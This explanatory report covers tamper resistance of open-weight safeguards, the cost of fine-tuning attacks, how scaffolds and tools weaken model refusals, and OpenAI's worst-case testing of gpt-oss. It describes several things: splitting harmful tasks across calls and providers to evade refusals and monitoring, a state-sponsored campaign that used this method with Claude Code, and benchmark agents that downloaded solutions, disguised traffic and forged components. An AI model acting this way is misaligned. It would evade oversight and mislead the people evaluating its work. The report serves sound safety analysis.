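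The choice of units explains only part of the difference. A defence that fails after 50 such steps has withstood training on only 800 examples, and many defences fail after about that many. Designers also tend to test their models against attacks similar to the ones they trained for. Outsiders can change the data, the method and the settings until an attack succeeds, as the automated search in TamperBench did.

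The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the safeguard's own designers. O'Brien and colleagues used more steps and more examples than any of the earlier studies they compared, but they made only four fine-tuning runs of this kind, two that adjusted all the weights and two that trained low-rank adapters. Hossain and colleagues searched much more widely for a better attack. A useful durability claim would give the number of steps, examples and tokens, the number of different attacks tried, and how much ability came back.

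### What an attack costs

Even 10,000 training steps cost less than $30. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight for every token, so training a model with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ calculations. As in the table, this cost assumes a rented chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful calculations a second and costs $3 an hour.

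| Training of a 6.9-billion-weight model | Time on one chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | Under 3 minutes | 13 cents |
| 500 steps | 26 minutes | $1.30 |
| 10,000 steps | 9 hours | $26 |
| Pretraining from scratch on 550 billion tokens | 22 months | $47,000 |

Using many chips at once shortens the time without changing the cost much, which fits Casper and colleagues' estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Training a model with ten times as many weights for the same number of steps would cost roughly ten times as much. The last row is an upper limit on what any safeguard in the weights can achieve, because an attacker could train a replacement if the model proved too resistant. This limit is very high for the largest models, so defences could in principle improve a lot.

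Good training data could cost an attacker far more than computing. The WMDP datasets and tests, which include the documents used to attack the filtered models, cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get substantial help from experts, perhaps more for truly dangerous data, though they don't know how good the data would have to be. If their estimate is right, the number of training steps measures only the computing, which is the cheapest part of the attack.

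How much resistance is enough therefore depends on who is changing the model. The accountancy firm only needs safeguards that survive harmless training, and those of filtered models have survived more than 10,000 steps of it. Resistance to a few hundred steps of harmful training is useful mainly in a hosted service, since anyone with the skill and equipment to run 100 steps on open weights can almost certainly run several thousand.

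Filtering may be a bigger obstacle to a small group with programming skills but no training in biology. To restore the missing knowledge, the group would need someone who could recognise good material, which is the kind of expertise it wanted from the model. It could instead give the model scientific papers, but would still have to find the right ones. A state laboratory could pay for both the data and the experts, so none of the resistance measured so far would stop it. However, it would also gain less from the model than a novice would.

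These distinctions hold only while people keep their altered models to themselves. A developer who wants to keep novices from getting dangerous help therefore needs safeguards that can withstand tampering by the most capable person willing to share their altered model.

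## How scaffolds change what a model can do and which safeguards apply

A scaffold can change what M can do without changing its weights, by giving it tools and extra attempts that it didn't have in the developer's tests. A scaffold can also use M in situations that its refusal training didn't cover, because developers have mostly taught and tested refusals in conversation.

### Five ways to improve a finished model

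*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts post-training enhancements into five kinds. Suppose the accountancy firm wants M to work out clients' tax bills. It could give M a calculator and a search engine (tool use), or show it some solved cases and ask it to reason step by step (prompting). It could write a program in which one copy of M lists the steps and other copies carry them out (scaffolding). It could have M answer each question 20 times and keep the most common answer (choosing among answers). Or it could fine-tune M on better examples, perhaps ones that M wrote and a program checked (generating data).

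Davidson and colleagues use "scaffolding" in a narrow sense. More broadly, a scaffold is the software around a model, which can include everything on this list except the extra training.

### Compute-equivalent gain

These enhancements help with different tasks, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing used in training to get the same improvement without the enhancement. If a model trained with an amount of computing $C$ reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need $C'$ to reach that score, then

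$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

In one case, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 answers to each maths word problem, and a version of the same model trained to judge answers picked the best. Together they outscored a model with 175 billion weights that had no judge. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the method improved results by more than a 26-fold increase in training computing would have. Training the judge took about 0.05 per cent of the original training computing, but each final answer took about 200 times as much computing as before.

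The figure of 26 is a lower limit because the small model beat the large one instead of matching it. Davidson and colleagues sometimes made a closer estimate by assuming that each doubling of training compute adds the same number of points to a score. In another maths experiment, a better-trained judge added 8 points, and using about 200 times as much training compute added 20. The better judge was therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by about $200^{8/20}$, or roughly 8.

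| Kind of enhancement | Example | Estimated gain in 2023 | One-time computing, as a share of training | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Calculator, search engine, calendar and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores several courses of action and reflects on failures | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
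| Choosing among answers | Best of 100 answers, picked by a trained judge | Over 26 on maths problems | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Generating data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on easier science and maths tests, over 67 on harder ones | About 10% | Unchanged |

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single one. They took the results from other researchers, who had an incentive to choose tests that suited their own techniques. A high gain, such as the 1.2 million from one of their calculations, can also mean that extra training barely helps with a task, so matching even a modest improvement would take an enormous amount of computing.

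The measure also doesn't work for many agents. A model without tools can't browse a website or run a program, however long its developer trains it, so no amount of training compute would match the improvement from adding tools.

Post-training enhancements are a problem for safety cases because far more people could afford to improve a leading model than to train one. The estimated cost of fine-tuning for these enhancements was typically less than 1 per cent of the cost of the original training.

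### One model in several scaffolds

More recent studies usually run one model in several scaffolds and count how many tasks it completes in each. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best scaffolds had their greatest advantage over a basic one in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate on a software test by almost 40 per cent. The gap later appeared to narrow. The institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds were becoming less useful, the test had become too easy, or scaffold builders hadn't yet caught up with the newest models.

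*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with different scaffolds on 139 questions that required skills such as web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acted, read the result and acted again. Another made the model write a full plan before it started, and a third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

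In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks, comparing a scaffold whose only tool was a command line with two that also had tools for reading, searching and editing files. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collected published scores for software tasks.

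| Model | Tasks | Gap between lowest and highest score, in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Software | 15.6 | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software | 0.8 | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software, original SWE-bench Pro | 9.5 | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Harder general questions | 28 | Starace |
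| GPT-5.5 | Harder general questions | 6 | Starace |
| Inkling | Software, revised SWE-Bench Pro | 7.5 | Dan and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | Software, revised SWE-Bench Pro | 1.7 | Dan and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | Software, revised SWE-Bench Pro | 0.9 | Dan and colleagues |

The largest gap, 28 points, leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Starace's simple loop also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, and the models' built-in reasoning modes were off throughout, so the result may not hold for the way people normally use these models.

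Some of the small gaps are also weak evidence that the scaffold makes little difference, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 solved at least 95 per cent of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. Kimi K3 still used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another, so a user could solve twice as many tasks for the same money by choosing the second. GLM-5.3 used about the same number of tokens per solved task in all three.

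An elaborate scaffold may not measurably improve a model's performance. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the non-profit METR, compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents with the general-purpose scaffolds METR uses to test models. It measured time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete about half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's simple loop in 50.7 per cent of samples. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5 per cent. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tests run without human input.

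### Why the gains are hard to predict

Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code on METR's tasks, but on SWE-bench Pro it scored 55.4 per cent in Claude Code and 45.9 per cent in a standard scaffold. The difference between the tasks probably explains part of this contrast. Faults in SWE-bench Pro may explain some of the rest, since Dan and colleagues later had to repair or discard 480 of its 731 tasks. Davidson and colleagues had already found that benefits varied by task. The model with a calculator, a translator and other tools improved greatly at arithmetic but hardly at all at translation.

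Enhancements can also overlap. Two enhancements with gains of 5 and 4 might have a combined gain of 20 if they correct different weaknesses, but barely more than 5 if both mainly catch the same arithmetic errors. Davidson and colleagues reproduce an example from AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems. Its developers added six techniques one after another and raised the share of problems solved from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent, but three of the additions slightly lowered the score.

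Some enhancements help little until a model is strong enough to use them. For instance, small language models gained little from seeing solved examples, while larger ones could learn a task from them. If an enhancement doesn't help M, a developer therefore can't assume that it won't help M's successor. Starace had predicted the opposite trend, that the strongest models would depend less on their scaffolds. GPT-5.5 fitted the prediction, but on the harder questions Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did.

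Attempts to forecast the total have made little progress. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, extended the 2023 estimates to see how quickly enhancements were improving. Their figures were very rough, and they concluded that forecasters needed new experiments, particularly on how enhancements combine and how much they help with dangerous tasks. Most of the tests above involve harmless work, but better access to tools also consistently improved results on the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers leave a margin for gains not yet discovered.

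### Refusals in conversation and in action

In a conversation, a model refuses by writing that it won't help. An agent also has to refrain from issuing the harmful command, and a model that has learned to write refusals may not have learned to do that. If refusal training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, as Qi and colleagues argued, it may have less effect when the output begins with a command instead of a sentence.

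*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) measured how refusals change as a model moves from talking to acting. The researchers gave eight open-weight models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a test that pairs harmful tasks with tools for carrying them out. They kept each request the same and changed the setting. The table shows refusal rates for five of the models.

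| Model | Plain conversation | Instructions for an agent, but no tools | Tools visible, but asked to reply in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |

Refusals fell in all eight models between plain conversation and tool use, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Instructions written for an agent had no consistent effect by themselves, but the presence of tools lowered refusals even when the researchers asked for a reply in words. A language model judged the replies in the tests without tools, while a program looked for the relevant commands in the tests with tools. This change in scoring may account for some of the drop, but it can't explain why refusals kept falling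 after the tools were in place.

The models evidently still detected that the requests were harmful, since Rodríguez and colleagues found a signal of harmfulness in the models' internal activity with and without tools. But when tools were present, that signal had to be considerably stronger before the models refused. Guo and colleagues found something similar after fine-tuning, when models could still recognise harmful requests but this no longer led them to refuse.

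Conversational tests can therefore be a poor guide to what an agent will do. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models the same 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, first in chat and then with tools. Once they had tools, the models issued unsafe commands for between 10 and 52 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat, depending on the model. The model with the lowest figure used tools for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those uses was unsafe, so it wasn't necessarily more careful than the others. The tool versions of the requests were also worded somewhat differently from the chat versions, because they named the tools.

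A model can refuse a request and issue the forbidden command at the same time. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran six leading models through 17,420 simulated exchanges in workplaces such as schools, law offices and drug companies. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 wrote 266 refusals, and 211 of them accompanied a forbidden command. When the instructions stressed safety, between 1 and 31 per cent of refusals accompanied a forbidden command, depending on the model.

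Some of these cases may be less serious than they sound, because a model might have looked at the records, realised what they were and then declined to go on. The simulated tools returned all their data whatever the model asked for, so in most of the workplaces any use of a sensitive tool counted as forbidden. Even so, a tester who read only the final message would have recorded every one of these exchanges as a successful refusal.

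Cartagena and Teixeira also found that a model can look safe because it rarely acts. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden commands in 80 per cent of exchanges, while the other five models did so in 21 to 33 per cent. In exchanges where the model used a tool, all six avoided forbidden commands only 11 to 24 per cent of the time.

Tools that only supply information can still weaken a model's refusals. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests with pictures, and tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. With the tools, the share of requests the models failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and it rose for every model on all three sets of requests.

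Takehi and colleagues think that tool results bury the original request. They found more failures in exchanges with more tool calls, but this alone proves little, because a model that is about to refuse has no reason to use a tool. They got better evidence by repeating the request and picture just before the final answer, which reduced failures by 7.6 per cent. What the tools returned seemed to matter less, since a fake zoom tool that always returned the original picture weakened refusals about as much as a real one.

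Scaffolds don't weaken every kind of safe behaviour. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 responses from six models, produced either directly or through one of three scaffolds. A simple loop and a scaffold with several cooperating agents each lowered safety scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance as negligible. The tests covered bias, flattery, truthfulness and needless refusals, but not harmful actions. The most likely explanation for the studies' different results is that running a model in a loop does little harm in itself, and that safety worsens when the model has tools to use.

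### Tasks split between calls and models

Gringras's third scaffold lowered safety scores by 7.3 points. It broke each question into parts, sent them to the model in separate calls and combined the replies. The parts usually left out the multiple-choice options, so the model answered a different question from the one in the test. The effect varied greatly between models. On the flattery test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with this scaffold and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. The experiment shows how much a model's reply depends on what the scaffold passes to it, even when nobody is trying to deceive the model.

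A scaffold can also leave out the purpose of a task. Suppose an employer wants to find out which of its staff are pregnant so it can dismiss them before they take leave. M would probably refuse if it were given the whole request at once. But the employer's scaffold asks M to sort calendar entries in one call, summarise changes in working hours in another, and rank names by a spreadsheet column in a third. Each of these is ordinary office work, so M has no reason to refuse.

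Stronger refusals wouldn't solve this, because no single call contains the information that would justify refusing it. The lender's 5,000 polite letters got past a filter for the same reason. Harmless commands can also combine to cause harm. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment in which attacks built from individually harmless tool calls succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

A provider can look for patterns across one account's calls, but only the calls to its own models. If the employer sends the calendar to M, the working hours to another company's model and the spreadsheet to an open-weight model on its own computer, each provider sees only a fragment and nobody monitors the last step. The providers could reconstruct the task only by pooling their customers' records, which would be hard to reconcile with privacy commitments like Microsoft's. Combining models also lets someone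 use a powerful hosted model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a job and a weaker model that doesn't refuse requests for the rest.

It is unclear how much this adds to the risk in practice. Starace deliberately excluded combinations of different models from the comparison, and the refusal tests described above used one language model at a time.

### A documented misuse campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that the company investigated after detecting suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude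 Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the group "succeeded in a small number of cases".

SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that people chose the targets, but the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion work, from surveying the victims' systems to preparing stolen data for removal. Besides sparing the attackers this labour, the scaffold helped them get around the model's refusals, because they divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocuous, according to *Chinese state-sponsored hackers exploit Anthropic's Claude AI* (2026).

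The model's refusals didn't stop the campaign, but Anthropic could see the activity because the model ran on its service. Within ten days, Anthropic had banned the accounts and notified victims and the authorities. It then improved its detection systems.

These figures come from Anthropic itself, and *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) reports that outside experts questioned parts of the company's account. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures the agent's share of the work, not how much it added to what the attackers could do. A skilled state-sponsored group might have broken into the same organisations without the agent, though probably with more people or more time.

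### Safeguards that a scaffold can add

A scaffold can also restrict a model by leaving out certain tools. The accountancy firm might let M read a client's file and draft a tax return but give it no command for submitting the return, so an accountant has to submit it. This limit works even if M's refusals fail, because the scaffold can't carry out a command it doesn't contain.

Dan and colleagues showed the value of such limits by accident, while trying to stop agents from cheating on their programming test. With internet access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-sharing websites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. The researchers then blocked every connection except the one to the model. This stopped all such downloads, as well as a request that Gemini had disguised as permitted traffic.

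Some agents responded by forging software components they could no longer download. The forgeries passed in the agents' own workspaces but failed when the researchers tested the work in a clean copy. A scaffold may therefore need an independent check on the result as well as limits on what the agent can do.

Cartagena and Teixeira compared a scaffold that only logged forbidden commands with one that blocked them and masked personal data. Logging alone did not change how the models behaved. With neutral instructions, blocking and masking reduced the share of exchanges in which a model revealed personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points. The models kept trying the forbidden commands at about the same rate, although the experiment could have missed a modest decline. The protection therefore depended on the block, and the same attempts would succeed if someone removed it.

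A log lets someone discover misuse and reconstruct what happened, but it can't prevent harm by itself. An approval step can, if the person approving pays attention. An accountant who approves one tax return a day will probably read it, while one who has to approve 200 file openings a day may soon click without looking. The firm would do better to require approval only for actions it can't undo.

Standing instructions are also part of the scaffold, and they can strengthen or weaken safeguards. Cartagena and Teixeira added a few sentences telling the models to check that each action was authorised. GPT-5.2 then avoided forbidden commands in 73 per cent of exchanges, up from 31 per cent. When they told it to use its tools freely instead, the figure fell to 16 per cent. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, safety instructions reduced unsafe commands in all five models but didn't eliminate them in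 any.

Safeguards can make an agent less useful. In a prompt injection attack, a web page or email contains hidden instructions that the agent may follow. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which a detector cut the success rate of such attacks from 58 to 8 per cent. The detector also cut the share of tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack, from 69 to 41 per cent. A builder whose customers complain about unfinished tasks has a reason to switch the detector off.

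Whoever controls the scaffold can remove the safeguards built into it. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, removing the blocking and logging meant not loading the software that did it. The accountancy firm can drop its approval step without asking M's provider, but the firm's clients can't drop it. A provider can build safeguards into its own agent, as Anthropic can with Claude Code, but a customer with direct access to the model can write a different agent. METR and Starace both ran hosted models in their own scaffolds.

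The developer of a hosted model keeps its filters and monitoring whatever scaffold is used, but the developer of an open-weight model has neither. In both cases, the developer can rely on permissions, approval steps and logs only in agents it runs itself, or where it can check that other builders have kept them.

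## Estimating the worst case before release

A developer that publishes M's weights can't control what other people do with them, but it can try the same changes first. It assumes an attacker with a stated budget and skill level, modifies a private copy of M as that attacker could, and measures how well the copy performs dangerous tasks. It then compares the result with a danger threshold and with the performance of models that attackers already have.

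*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier open-weight releases usually came with figures for how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those figures describe the version that a determined attacker is least likely to use. Measuring the safety gap is more informative because the tester removes the refusals, but an attacker can also train a model to get better at a dangerous task. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company removed its refusals and trained it to get better at dangerous tasks.

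### Choosing the attacker

The result depends heavily on the assumed attacker. A programmer with $5,000 and a free week could remove M's refusals and perhaps connect it to a search engine. A team with $5 million, six months and several biologists could also collect expert data, train M on it for a long time and build an elaborate scaffold.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each has several tiers. Money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. The attributes can vary separately, so a small extremist cell might have little money but plenty of time and a member with a relevant degree.

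Few developers are this specific. Zhang compared the published safety policies of 12 companies and found that Magic, an AI coding company, described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies mention only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe an attacker at all. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major developers of open-weight models, have published little of this kind. Without a shared description of the attacker, comparisons between models can mislead. If one developer spends $10,000 attacking its model and another spends $1 million, the second model may look more dangerous only because its developer tried harder.

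*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses four broader groups: ordinary users who rely on other people's tools, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3. It recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do, partly because such an actor can publish an altered copy for everyone else.

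The model's size also affects who can change it. gpt-oss-120b fits on one high-end chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights, needs 16 H200 chips just to run at full precision, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). A compressed version runs on four newer chips. An attacker without this hardware would have to rent it.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

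Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this attacker could train gpt-oss much further but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch.

That assumption depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6.3 million at $3 per chip-hour. A seven-figure budget could pay for the final training run, though probably not for the data, staff and failed experiments that came before it.

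The researchers used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which most real attackers don't have. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

#### Biology

OpenAI trained the biology version on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser more effectively. OpenAI compared the model's test scores with those of scientists with doctorates in relevant fields. Some questions tested tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up in a laboratory or from colleagues.

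| Test | Expert score for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | 20% | Above | Below |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two | About equal |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54%; 42% for the median expert | Below both | Below |
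| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below | Below |

o3 was a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model is above that threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The comparison with o3 was therefore a way of judging whether fine-tuned gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms.

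The model improved partly because it stopped refusing to answer. The released model scored zero on the long written answers because it declined to give any, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. On ProtocolQA, which asks for practical corrections, the fine-tuned version still scored below the experts, even after the researchers added training material aimed at this weakness.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had a browser. In OpenAI's comparisons, fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests another open model came close. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology.

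Taking the most common answer from many independent attempts didn't improve the biology scores. This fits the other evidence that scaffolds help unevenly. If the model lacks a piece of knowledge, most of its attempts may be wrong in the same way.

Another comparison tested part of OpenAI's data filtering. The company had roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets that it used to train gpt-oss, but hadn't done so for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. After the researchers trained both to stop refusing, the two did about equally well in biology, so halving the material seems to have had little effect. This is only weak evidence against stricter filtering, since a model may learn a fact just as well from half as many documents. Wallace and colleagues suggest the result may also mean that an attacker couldn't gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on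 more biology.

#### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity version improved much less. OpenAI tested it on capture-the-flag challenges, which require exploiting a flaw to find hidden text, and on five simulated computer networks. Extra training seemed to raise its score slightly on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model scored 3 points below o3. Neither model could complete an attack on any of the simulated networks without help.

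There was less to gain in cybersecurity because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The browser also helped little, since the model didn't try to use it in 74 per cent of attempts and found helpful information with it in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from mistakes that weren't specific to hacking, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too soon on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, so a little more practice on security tasks didn't correct these habits.

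The researchers then tried other methods, including training on another model's successful solutions and a scaffold that proposed several next steps and chose the best. None added more than four percentage points.

Simply trying again was more effective, but it took a great many attempts. OpenAI's measure, pass@k, is the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If there are $N$ challenges and the model has a chance $p_i$ of solving challenge $i$ in one attempt, then with independent attempts the expected score is

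$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each easier challenge on any one attempt and a 0.5 per cent chance of solving each harder one, with equal numbers of both. With 12 attempts at each, it would solve about half of the set, nearly all of them easier ones. With 367 attempts at each, it would solve about 92 per cent, because it would usually solve even a harder challenge at least once.

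OpenAI reported scores for 12 attempts and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. Whether needing that many attempts matters depends on the attack. A well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own computers could tolerate hundreds of failures, but that many attempts against a company's live network would probably attract attention. The number of attempts a test allows is therefore another assumption about the attacker.

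OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High threshold in either subject.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to examine the method before publication. METR reviewed an early draft and transcripts from a similar attack on o4-mini, then made 17 recommendations, six of which it marked as urgent. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth. In its table, METR counts eight of the 17 as carried out, but it says OpenAI reported nine in its model card.

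OpenAI improved the study by correcting an earlier version of ProtocolQA, which had overestimated performance, and rerunning all the models. It also added training material closer to that test, stated its assumptions about the attacker, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability.

Outside reviewers gave OpenAI 22 recommendations, and it acted on 11. It rejected a recommendation to leave ProtocolQA out of its danger thresholds, which was made on the grounds that the test covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that ProtocolQA gave a safety signal that no other test provided. Dropping it would have removed the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten OpenAI's expert baselines, although o3 also scored below the experts on the new TroubleshootingBench.

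METR's unresolved complaint was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology internally before running the tests, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model beat the 63 per cent baseline and none beat the 80 per cent one, and without the thresholds an outsider can't tell whether such a score counts towards High. OpenAI says it also weighs other evidence, which is reasonable but makes its conclusion even harder to check.

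In its review, METR could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account. METR says the approval process didn't alter its conclusions, though it removed a reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request.

### Why the real worst case may be worse

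A test of this kind gives a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Let $c(m)$ be the dangerous capability of a modified model $m$, and let $M(B)$ be the set of all modified models that an attacker with resources $B$ could make. The worst case is

$$W(B) = \max_{m \in M(B)} c(m).$$

The developer can make only a few of the models in $M(B)$. If it makes 20 versions of M and the best completes 40 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks, the worst case is at least 40 per cent, apart from measurement error. A version it didn't make might complete 60 per cent. An attacker with more resources could make every model in $M(B)$ and others too, so $W(B)$ never falls as $B$ grows.

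Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, although other researchers had improved cybersecurity results by letting one agent delegate tasks to others. They didn't use specialised security software throughout or combine gpt-oss with other models. More pretraining might also have restored knowledge that OpenAI's filters had removed.

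The same score can still overestimate what a weaker attacker would achieve. Preparing some of OpenAI's biology data took more expertise than a novice would have, so a novice working alone would probably do worse than the researchers. In cybersecurity, the failure of several quite different methods makes a large gain from another similar method less likely, though it doesn't rule it out.

Separate groups can also combine their resources without meaning to. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains an open-weight model at great expense and publishes the result. Suppose the start-up spends $20 million on a model for designing medicines. An attacker could then cheaply remove its refusals and have a model that cost far more than OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could spend. OpenAI excluded this possibility from its study.

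An attacker can also wait for better techniques. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 will be able to apply the training methods and scaffolds of 2028 to the same weights. OpenAI could repeat its tests then, but it couldn't withdraw the model if the results were worse.

Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing kinds of tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4.6 is a hosted model, so Anthropic could still rely on other safeguards.

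### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than it had for its earlier releases. The argument is that withholding a model deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool and does little good if attackers can already download an equally dangerous one.

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to be dangerous, but it compared it with other open models largely as their developers had released them, using jailbreaks where necessary to get past refusals. With the same training, the other models would presumably have scored higher, and the risk added by gpt-oss would have looked even smaller. This makes the method somewhat less likely to underestimate marginal risk, but it provides little information about how dangerous the existing models could become.

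A hosted model is a less suitable baseline for marginal risk than an open-weight one. Even if a new model matches a hosted model's ability, publishing its weights gives attackers that ability without monitoring or the risk of losing their account. For biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. This version served as a rough upper limit on what someone could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting up a harmful task. Real users of o3 would have had to get past its safeguards first.

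A more serious objection is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose experts agree that a score of 60 on some test indicates serious danger. The best open model scores 40, and each developer releases a model only if it scores no more than 3 points above the best one already available. After seven releases, the best open model could score 61 even though every developer followed the rule, because each release raises the score that the next model is compared against.

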